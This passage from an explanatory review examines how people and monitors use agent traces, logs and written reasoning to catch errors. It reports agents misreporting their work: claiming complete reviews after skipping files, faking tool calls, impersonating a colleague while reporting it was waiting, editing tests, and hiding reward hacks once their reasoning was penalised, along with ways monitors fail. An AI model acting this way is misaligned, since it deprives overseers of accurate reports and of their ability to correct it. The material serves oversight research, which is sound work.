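A trace can also contradict an explanation when the result is correct. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked them to work out whether photon arrival times can distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good method is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share averages 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, because part of a muon's straight track sends its light to the detector in one sharp burst.

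Three of the five agents that worked without hints calculated a similar-looking measure, the share of photons that arrive in the first 20 to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated them well. The agents explained that electrons produce the sharper first burst, when in fact muons do. The electrons' share was higher because they had produced about eight times as many photons, and a few arrived very late. These late photons lengthened the event, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce few photons, both averaged 51% and the measure no longer separated them.

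Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and found it in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. A lender could meet the same problem if the Norvane report correctly says that earnings rose but attributes the rise to cost cuts when it came from selling a building. A forecast based on that explanation would be wrong, even though this year's figure is right.

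An agent that is honest about one point can still mislead about another. Eulig gave five agents a false hint about the physics. All five rejected it after looking at their data, but one then defended its choice of method with claims that its tables contradicted.

Eulig, a physicist, found the contradictions by comparing each agent's final report with its data. Four of the seven cases only required using the agent's explanation to predict the result at a different distance, then checking that prediction against figures the agent already had. The other three needed a new calculation, because none of those agents had tried the one-nanosecond method. A reviewer who read every line of their logs would not have found the number that refuted their explanations. The reviewer would have had to know about the better method and apply it to the raw data.

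The two checks catch all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the runs, so this isn't a detection rate. One person classified all 28 runs, which came from a single simulation, so they show that agents make this kind of mistake but not how often.

### A diagram of the finished run

Unlike a model, which can read a whole log, a person has to choose where to look. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested whether a diagram helps people choose. Their tool, Trace2Flow, converts the record of a finished run into boxes for the steps and arrows for the data passed between them. Users can click on a box to see that step's inputs and outputs, and can rerun the step.

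Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs with and without the diagram. They read a description of the job and the prompt, watched a replay of the run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Even without the diagram, they saw more than the final artifact, because the replay included a checklist of steps and the agent's current activity.

Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) without the diagram and 15 of 23 (65%) with it. If we treat the sessions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 62 percentage points. The diagram probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The results also varied by task.

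| Error in the run | Without the diagram | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a job applicant's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a third sheet, for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added all customer reviews to a spreadsheet, including ones already there | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

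The diagram helped most with the swapped articles, where the arrows led to the wrong places. For the books, one participant pointed to the gap in the diagram and said, "There should be a third branch." The diagram helped least with the job applicant, where the agent had carried out all the right steps and the error was a single fact in a CV. With five or six sessions in each cell, one more correct judgement would change a rate by 17 to 20 percentage points, so the ranking of the tasks is only suggestive.

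Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study could not measure false alarms. The study therefore cannot rule out that the diagram made participants more suspicious as well as better informed.

Wu and colleagues also watched screen recordings to see how participants reached their judgements.

| What the participant checked | Correct without the diagram | Correct with it |
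|---|---|---|
| No visible check | 0 of 3 | |
| Results only | 1 of 10 | |
| Diagram only | | 0 of 2 |
| Results and diagram, without comparing them | | 4 of 8 |
| One source against another | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Checking only the results worked in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant who accepted the faulty screening of job applicants had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the agent had done the task. Comparing sources, such as the prompt and the spreadsheet, worked in 17 of 23 sessions.

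These figures don't prove that comparing sources causes success, because participants chose how to check. Careful people may both compare sources more often and notice more, and some participants may have compared sources because they already suspected an error. The diagram also seems to have done more than get people to compare sources more often. Participants compared sources in 13 sessions with the diagram and 10 without it. If nothing else had changed, and each way of checking had kept its success rate from the sessions without the diagram, correct judgements would have risen from 7 to only 8 or 9.

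Graphical traces help people answer specific questions too. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about coding agents' runs, such as where an error had occurred. They got 95% right with a graphical trace and 76% with the agent's ordinary log. But people who are asked where an error occurred already know that there was one.

### Long traces and shorter ones

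*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three less encouraging studies by a team mostly from Microsoft Research. The studies tested how well people find errors made by Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser for a user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. They could follow a text log and screenshots, and could step in to correct the agent. They and the agent still got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. The hardest task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts at it failed. In six of these attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't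 using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. (In one run of a different task the log itself was wrong, listing three items added to an order when the agent had added two.)

Most participants complained that the log was long and repetitive. Software engineers seem to have similar trouble. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

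The second study tested three shorter displays, each with annotated screenshots and access to the full trace. Participants judged finished answers to questions that required browsing the web.

| Display | What it contains | Correct on wrong answers | Correct on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
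| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions behind the answer | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers are 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The specification looks best, with a detection advantage of roughly 65 points, compared with 31 for the flowchart. But each display came with its own three questions, so some of the gap may come from easier errors. Participants also spent longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have done better because its checklist gave them less information about the process, so they had to look at the trace themselves.

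When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Others were reassured because the display offered evidence for each point, though several of them hadn't opened all of it.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

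| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages are detailed enough to calculate the underlying counts. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The new interface therefore saved time but did not increase the number of errors caught.

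Twelve people are too few to settle the question. The confidence interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for misplaced confidence barely excludes zero change. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the interfaces.

The way the checklists were written probably explains the rise in misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, they gave it a green tick. Participants who relied on the ticks were relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. They also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The freelancers in Recchia's second experiment similarly became more confident in wrong answers as they researched them.

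*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that links web agents' answers to evidence. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82% with the tool, but the gain was not statistically significant.

### What a diagram of the process leaves out

Trace2Flow's diagram helped its users, while the flowchart was the weakest of the three displays in the Microsoft study. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared Trace2Flow's diagram with a chat window and a checklist. In the Microsoft study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared one summary with another, and every participant also had the full trace. Neither study had a group that saw only the final artifact, so neither measures the full value of a trace to a person.

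The kind of error probably matters more. Two of Wu's four errors changed the data's route, so the diagram looked wrong. In the Microsoft studies, the agent usually took sensible steps but carried one out badly. A box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

A diagram of the Norvane run would have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the analysis agent never received the firm's lending rule, no arrow would lead from the rule to the ratio, and the manager might notice. If the extraction agent recorded 320 instead of 360, every box and arrow would still be in the right place, so to catch the error the manager would have to open the extraction step and compare its output with the balance sheet.

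Structural errors are also easy to miss when they appear as something missing from the diagram. In the task with customer reviews, the agent read the existing reviews but never used them to filter the new ones, so the diagram lacked an arrow. Only two of six participants noticed. The missing branch for non-fiction books was easier to spot, perhaps because the job description mentioned three sheets and participants could count them. Reviewers therefore need some idea of what a diagram should contain.

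A sensible process is usually weak evidence of a sound result. Suppose 20% of runs are faulty, and the process looks sensible in 95% of sound runs and 85% of faulty ones. Seeing a sensible process should lower a reviewer's estimated chance of a fault from 20% to about 18%. The participants who accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed logical gave the process far more weight than that.

### Off by one frame

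The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed did better with traces, partly because its researchers had written the tasks and knew how an agent should do them. They caught the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group because the trace showed no step where it averaged each fly separately. Like the missing branch in Wu's study, this was a structural error, and the reviewers had a correct procedure to compare it with.

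Another task at the laboratory allows an error that is much harder to see. An agent has to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. It calculates each leg's speed from its position in every video frame, smooths out the noise and applies a cutoff. It must also check a second file that records when the fly is walking, because the labels are meaningless when the fly is standing still or grooming.

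The lead researcher, Ryo, first looks at a plot of the two front legs. If they don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Ryo can quickly catch a gross error this way without reading the log, but also described a fault the check can miss. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent passes frame numbers from one to the other without adjusting them, every label moves by one frame. The code runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible because the legs still alternate.

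A full trace would contain the code that caused the shift, so a reviewer who knew about the two numbering systems and checked that handoff could find the error. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had calculated speed, smoothed it and applied the cutoff would find every step present and in the right order. That reviewer would be more likely to catch the error by comparing a few labels with the video when a leg lands or lifts off.

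## Whether the trace reports what happened

Software saved the code that shifts a fly's labels by one frame, so that code is in the trace regardless of what the agent wrote about its work. Other parts of a trace are less reliable. A trace can hold three kinds of record, and each supports different conclusions.

| Record | Example from the Norvane run | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Event log, kept by the software that runs the agent | The extraction agent opened the balance sheet and saved a table with 320 in the debt cell | That these events happened |
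| The agent's account of its actions | "I checked all 30 figures against the filings" | Only that the agent wrote this |
| The model's written reasoning | "This line may already include loans due this year" | That the model wrote this before filling in the cell, but not that it affected the figure |

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone reading only those reports would blame a slow colleague, but the event log records that the agent renamed its account and messaged the wrong person.

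An event log is this reliable only if the agent can't tamper with it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their event logs. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. The files for each job were short enough for every model to process at once. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the agent's final report disclosed the untouched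 files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading. An agent's claim to have read everything is weak evidence that it did. Agents read every file in only 32% of runs. Even if they made the claim in all 366 of those runs, it would be true in only 366 of 775 cases (47%).

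Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects when they skipped files but claimed a complete review, and 32.4% when they touched every file. They missed even more (76.8%) when they admitted to gaps, but in those cases they had warned readers that the review was incomplete.

The 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Five jobs are also a small sample. On the other hand, an agent can touch a file without reading much of it, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. More capable models may not solve the problem, since within the Claude and GPT families they were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead once they had skipped something. Requiring agents to use subagents raised coverage, but 83 to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending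 on the model, still did not disclose the gap.

An agent may leave an action out of its report without trying to hide it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition that limited ability to the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The original wording may have allowed the engine, in which case the model had no violation to hide.

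Reading the log without the agent's report can also mislead. *Truthgate* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on programming tasks made impossible by a contradictory test. In the first version, the instructions did not forbid editing tests, and nine runs were labeled false claims of success based on the log alone. In all nine, the agent had changed the contradictory test and said so in its report. A Claude model that compared the reports with the logged facts found no hidden failure in any of the 36 runs on impossible tasks, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 8%.

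### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a long passage of reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call it *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test is to ask a model the same question with and without an outside influence, such as a hint. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out part of what produced the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used a version in which a second model looks for signs of the influence in the reasoning without seeing the final answer.

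Such tests give very different results for different models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined three older models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model generated an argument that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning the departure in its reasoning. A reviewer could catch Claude's departures by comparing its reasoning with the original instruction, but this comparison would not reveal the departures GPT-4o left unmentioned.

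*Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. It also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. In those cases, a manager who has only the answer misses the warning in the reasoning.

Buyers can't easily look up how faithful a particular model's trace is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

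The evaluator METR argued in a 2025 post, cited in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), that unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. One reason for optimism was that earlier failures came from questions the model could answer without writing anything down. If a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the important steps should appear in that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) weakens this argument with examples in which monitoring failed even though the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer.

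Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and monitorability separately. In their first case study, a monitor could tell whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In the second, about security flaws, they found internal signals that influenced the model's output, but a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

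### When training makes the reasoning look cleaner

Developers can make reasoning less informative by penalising what it contains. In a small training run, Google applied a penalty for *reward hacking*, which is scoring well without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

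Someone who searched the reasoning for those words would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when they had apparently become more common. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. If shortcuts still earn a good score, training favours taking them without mentioning them in the reasoning.

To estimate roughly how this affects a reviewer, suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a shortcut at the start of training and 26% more do at the end. Suppose also that the reviewer reads only the reasoning and notices every mention of a shortcut.

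| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Runs whose reasoning looks clean | 911 | 920 |
| Share of those that contain a shortcut | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Slightly more runs look clean at the end, but a clean-looking run is about four times as likely to contain a shortcut. The reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 89% to 64%.

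Google's evidence comes from one run that was not part of any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other runs. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The same problem can arise with any monitor whose verdicts feed into training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that a monitor that works well early in training may later stop detecting shortcuts. They instead confine what the model learns from detected shortcuts to a set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their tests, this also prevented shortcuts that the monitors couldn't detect, but the tests used only small models and simple monitors.

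### Disagreement about what counts as a check

Even with a complete event log, people may disagree about what it shows. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. A program credited the agent with a check if it repeated a calculation. One of the researchers then read a selection of the traces and judged whether the agent had genuinely verified anything. The published figures imply these counts:

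| | Person saw a genuine check | Person saw none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program found a check | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Program found none | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

They agreed on 67 of 81 traces, or 82.7%. That sounds good, but a program that never found a check would have agreed with the person on 75 of 81, or 92.6%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

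κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each gave as many positive and negative verdicts as they did here, but independently of the other. It is (6/81 × 16/81) + (75/81 × 65/81) = 0.758. The observed agreement is 0.827, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29.

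Most of the disagreements came from repeated calculations that weren't checks, for example when an agent was stuck in a loop. But two annotators who couldn't see earlier labels also had trouble agreeing with each other. On 40 randomly chosen traces, their kappa was also 0.29. This is a small sample of simple problems, though longer traces are unlikely to be easier to judge.

Agents often correct an error without any visible check. A calculator might return 29 when the right result is 30, and the agent continues with 30 without rerunning the calculation or commenting on it. Depending on the model, agents replaced between 10 and 85% of the wrong results whose effect the researchers could trace in this way. The final answer may be correct, but the log doesn't show why the agent rejected the tool's figure or whether it would do so again.

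### What an accurate log lacks

A log can accurately record a figure that is itself wrong. Adeniji and colleagues also gave agents chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules, which a model can't work out unaided. When agents retrieved a wrong value, they used it in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and they repeated the lookup in only 2 of 718. The researchers could identify these errors because their log also stored the true values. In an ordinary log, a manager would see a successful lookup and a correct use of its result.

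A log also can't directly show which sources the agent never opened. Smyth and colleagues could find skipped files because each job came with a full list to check against the log. The lending firm could do the same for the 12 documents in Norvane's folder, but not for the corrected annual report, which was never in the folder. Sometimes the software skips files before the agent starts. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes automated code-review tools that exclude certain files by rule. Some record how many they skipped, and others leave no record.

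Options that the agent never considered are harder still to detect, because there is no list of them. If the analysis agent tried five definitions of earnings, the log shows all five, but not that the firm's policy prescribes a sixth. The physics agents that never tried the one-nanosecond method left the same kind of gap. Written reasoning might mention options that the agent considered and rejected, but the agent may not write them all down.

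The log may show that a validator, a program that checks an output, accepted the work, but this doesn't prove that the validator was adequate. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build computer models of beams and frames for structural engineers. In 87.0% of 1,350 runs with only general guidance, the agents passed a check that a model existed, which required only a minimum number of parts. Only 25.0% of the runs passed a stricter check that compared the joints, members, supports and loads with a reference model. An engineer who saw only that the simpler check had passed would therefore know very little about whether the structure was right.

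### The case for traces

Even with these gaps, a trace gives a reviewer much more than the final artifact alone. Smyth and colleagues could identify the 409 false claims of a complete review because the software had recorded which files reached the agent. A program could find the skipped files without judging the quality of the work. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents ignored contrary evidence that a separate reviewer could have used. Very long traces remain a problem, and Wang and colleagues dropped seven over 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model would read them in one pass.

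An agent's reasoning is also worth reading, even though it is incomplete. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found that a model could detect reward hacking in programming tasks far better when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the agent, o3-mini, so reading the reasoning may help even a reviewer who is less capable than the agent.

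A reviewer can give more weight to an admission in the reasoning than to the absence of one. If the extraction agent writes that it ignored the loans due this year, the manager knows which line of the balance sheet to check, but the manager learns little if the agent doesn't mention them. At the end of Google's training run, the reasoning still mentioned 63.6% of the shortcuts, and a reviewer who couldn't read it would have had to find those shortcuts in the solutions.

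## Ways of exposing intermediate work

A manager who doubts Norvane's ratio can find the cause in the trace, but first has to work out which of its several thousand words to read. A statement's *provenance* is the path from the statement in the artifact back through the intermediate outputs to its source. Researchers have built some tools that reconstruct this path after a run and others that pass it from step to step. They have measured how well models and programs perform with such tools, but none of the four projects described next tested whether people catch more errors with them.

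### Following a claim back one layer at a time

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, check a finished text claim by claim, starting with the material that went directly into it and working back towards the sources. They represent the run as a directed graph. Each node is a piece of text, and an arrow from the table to the notes means that a step read the table when it wrote the notes. A stage number records how far along the pipeline each text is. A small graph for Norvane has five nodes:

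| Text | Stage | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet: long-term loans 320, loans due within a year 40 | 1 | (source) |
| Income statement: earnings 100 | 1 | (source) |
| Table: total debt 320, earnings 100 | 2 | Balance sheet, income statement |
| Notes: "Debt of $320 million is 3.2 times earnings" | 3 | Table |
| Report | 4 | Notes |

The retrieval agent doesn't appear because it copied documents without changing them.

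A language model splits the report into claims that someone could check separately. One of them is "Norvane's total debt is $320 million", which is false. A program then numbers the sentences one layer back, and a model returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't make up a quotation. The model uses this evidence to give an interim verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive". If it found no evidence, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported". The process then moves back another layer.

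| Round | Texts checked | Evidence selected | Interim verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes | "Debt of $320 million is 3.2 times earnings" | Fully supported |
| 2 | Table | Total debt 320 | Fully supported |
| 3 | Balance sheet, income statement | Long-term loans 320, loans due within a year 40 | Not fully supported |

After a supported or inconclusive verdict, the next round checks only the inputs to the texts that yielded evidence, which keeps the search small. After an unsupported verdict, it checks the inputs to every text just checked, in case the model overlooked something. The search stops when no layers remain, or after a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row, which the paper calls *q*. Here round 3 reaches the sources, so its verdict is final.

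VeriTrail locates the error by finding the last round in which the claim was still fully supported. That is round 2, where the evidence came from the table, so the error probably entered when the extraction agent made the table. The later agents only copied it. If the writing agent had invented a claim that the largest customer had renewed its contract, the notes would contain no support for it, the claim would fail in every round, and VeriTrail would place the error in the report itself. VeriTrail can't place an error if the claim received some inconclusive verdicts but no supported ones.

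VeriTrail compares claims only with what the pipeline read, so a figure copied faithfully from Norvane's uncorrected annual report would pass every round. It also does not check for omissions, because an omission produces no claim.

### What VeriTrail caught and missed

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two pipelines. One summarised 22 books by repeatedly summarising summaries, and the researchers extracted 734 claims from the results. The other answered 20 questions from 1,479 news articles, which yielded 560 claims, and each answer had a graph of about 114,000 nodes. People decided which claims the sources supported. Agreement among the five people who judged the news claims was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some of VeriTrail's apparent mistakes may be disagreements about how much support is enough.

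The table below treats unsupported claims as faulty and supported claims as sound. The advantages use unrounded figures. GPT-4o did the checking in the first three rows.

| Method | Books: detection / false alarms | Advantage | News: detection / false alarms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 87% / 17% | 69 points | 90% / 24% | 66 points |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 71% / 4% | 67 | 56% / 3% | 53 |
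| Search for the 15 most similar passages | 70% / 17% | 53 | 58% / 10% | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro reads all the sources | 31% / 10% | 22 | 70% / 55% | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini reads the sources | 18% / 1% | 16 | 29% / 6% | 23 |

With q = 1, checking stops at the first unsupported verdict. This catches more unsupported claims, but only 44% of the flagged book claims and 55% of the flagged news claims were unsupported. With q = 3, these shares rise to 76% and 85%. A manager who reads every flag would probably prefer q = 3 for routine reports and q = 1 for a very large loan. The models that read everything at once are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones might narrow the gap.

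Tracing the claim through the layers may not be what makes VeriTrail good at detection. A version that kept the tracing but chose evidence by text similarity, without a language model, did worse than searching the sources directly on the books, though better on the news articles. At least for the books, then, the gain came from having a model select the evidence, and tracing mainly helped by suggesting where an error had entered.

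That suggestion is unproven. Different versions of VeriTrail attributed errors to the stages in similar proportions, but the human labels covered only whether a claim was supported, not where it went wrong. The versions could therefore agree on the stages and still be wrong.

With GPT-4o and q = 1, checking cost $0.90 per book claim and $1.22 per news claim, compared with $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.09 and $0.14, so checking a text with about 30 claims would cost $3 to $4.

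People make the same kinds of mistakes as the model. It accepted a claim that Harry was a character's husband, based on a passage in which she was eager to see him again. It also accepted a claim that NATO had sent weapons to Ukraine, when the sources said that its members had. It rejected a true claim about Nike's sales in North America because the region's name was in a heading several lines above the figure. Norvane's accounts could cause the same error if the heading "Due within one year" were far from the $40 million. VeriTrail partly guards against this by giving the model the whole passage once it reaches a source document.

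### Links from a conclusion to the records behind it

VeriTrail needs a record of what went into each text. Often no such record exists, because an agent opened files, ran commands and revised its work in one long session. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside such a session and builds a map of it.

The bottom layer holds the messages, commands and results, which a program copies from the session's transcript. Above it, a language model groups related records into pieces of evidence and then into phases of work, such as inspecting data or validating a result. The model also adds labelled links to show that a step "uses" a file, "produces" a table or is "checked by" a test, or that evidence "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start from a conclusion, follow the "supports" links back, and open the original records. For Norvane, the path might run from the recommendation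 to the ratio, then to the table, and then to the command that read the balance sheet.

The tool has two demonstrations, both with the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and its tests passed. It then looked up how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard, wrote another test and ran the tests again. The final message reported a single passing run, but the map shows reviewers which test covered which behaviour and that the agent added the safeguard only after the first tests had passed.

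Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the links are correct. They acknowledge that everything above the copied records is a model's interpretation and may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, which is why they keep the records one click away. A false "supports" link could raise people's confidence in a wrong answer, as the green ticks did in the Microsoft display study. LEDGER also doesn't check whether a source is adequate, so it could correctly link the ratio to a table that is missing $40 million.

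### Passing a claim on with its status

Both tools work backwards from a finished run. The alternative is to keep provenance attached to each claim from the start. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou tested this in November 2026 on statements that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Each statement passed through five agents, and every agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although none could look anything up.

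In the baseline, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received a record with the claim, its support status, its source, any evidence and a history of who had handled it. All the models were small (4 to 8 billion parameters).

| After five agents | Text only | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unchanged, same model throughout | 63% | 97% |
| Meaning unchanged, five different models | 31% | 96% |
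| Share of details without support, same model throughout | 31% | 2% |
| Share of details without support, five different models | 59% | 3% |

The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show that provenance alone caused it. The record also put the claim in its own field, which an agent could copy, whereas asking for a "verified summary" of bare text may encourage the agent to add something. Cao and Dou say that future work should test the components separately. Agents also didn't always pass the records on intact. Mistral, the fourth model in the mixed chain, returned its record complete in only 65% of cases. The next model scored almost 100%, but the test compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, so a model could pass by copying a damaged record.

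Passing a claim along intact doesn't make it supported, but its label can be passed along too. If Norvane's extraction agent records "320, may leave out loans due this year", the format preserves that doubt whether or not the writing agent mentions it. If the extraction agent never doubted the figure, it would label it as supported by the balance sheet, which would make the error more convincing.

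### Choices the user never saw

A reviewer may also need to know about decisions that don't appear in the artifact as claims at all. AgentMonBench, released in October 2026, tests whether a monitor can spot them in software projects. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built three sets of 100 examples:

| Test | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Behaviour in the code that the task document no longer specifies, because the researchers deleted the requirement |
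| SilentSwap | Five places where the code contradicts the document although every existing test passes |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision in a real session that the user later objected to, using only the record up to that objection |

The monitors were eight language models. People checked the reference answers but didn't take the test. Each model worked once from the original material and once with a graph that a program builds by grouping related evidence. In FeedbackTrace, for example, the program groups a user's request with the agent's actions and replies.

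FeedbackTrace is closest to the manager's situation. The monitors had to name the most important decision in each session and cite evidence for it. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of sessions with the original record and 37 to 61% with the graph. Every session in this main test contained a decision worth raising, so FeedbackTrace also tested three models on 100 sessions, half of which contained nothing worth raising.

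| Monitor | Original record: detection / false alarms | Advantage | With the graph: detection / false alarms | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 2 points | 94% / 84% | 10 points |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 10 | 58% / 30% | 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 10 | 54% / 16% | 38 |

With the original record, all three models performed close to chance. They did much better on the other two sets, with advantages between 28 and 66 points, probably because those sets have a written specification to compare the code with. When the researchers examined the three models' failures on FeedbackTrace, the relevant events had been in the monitor's input every time, so showing the evidence was not enough for models too.

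The set is biased because it contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. A final reviewer most needs help with the decisions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to find.

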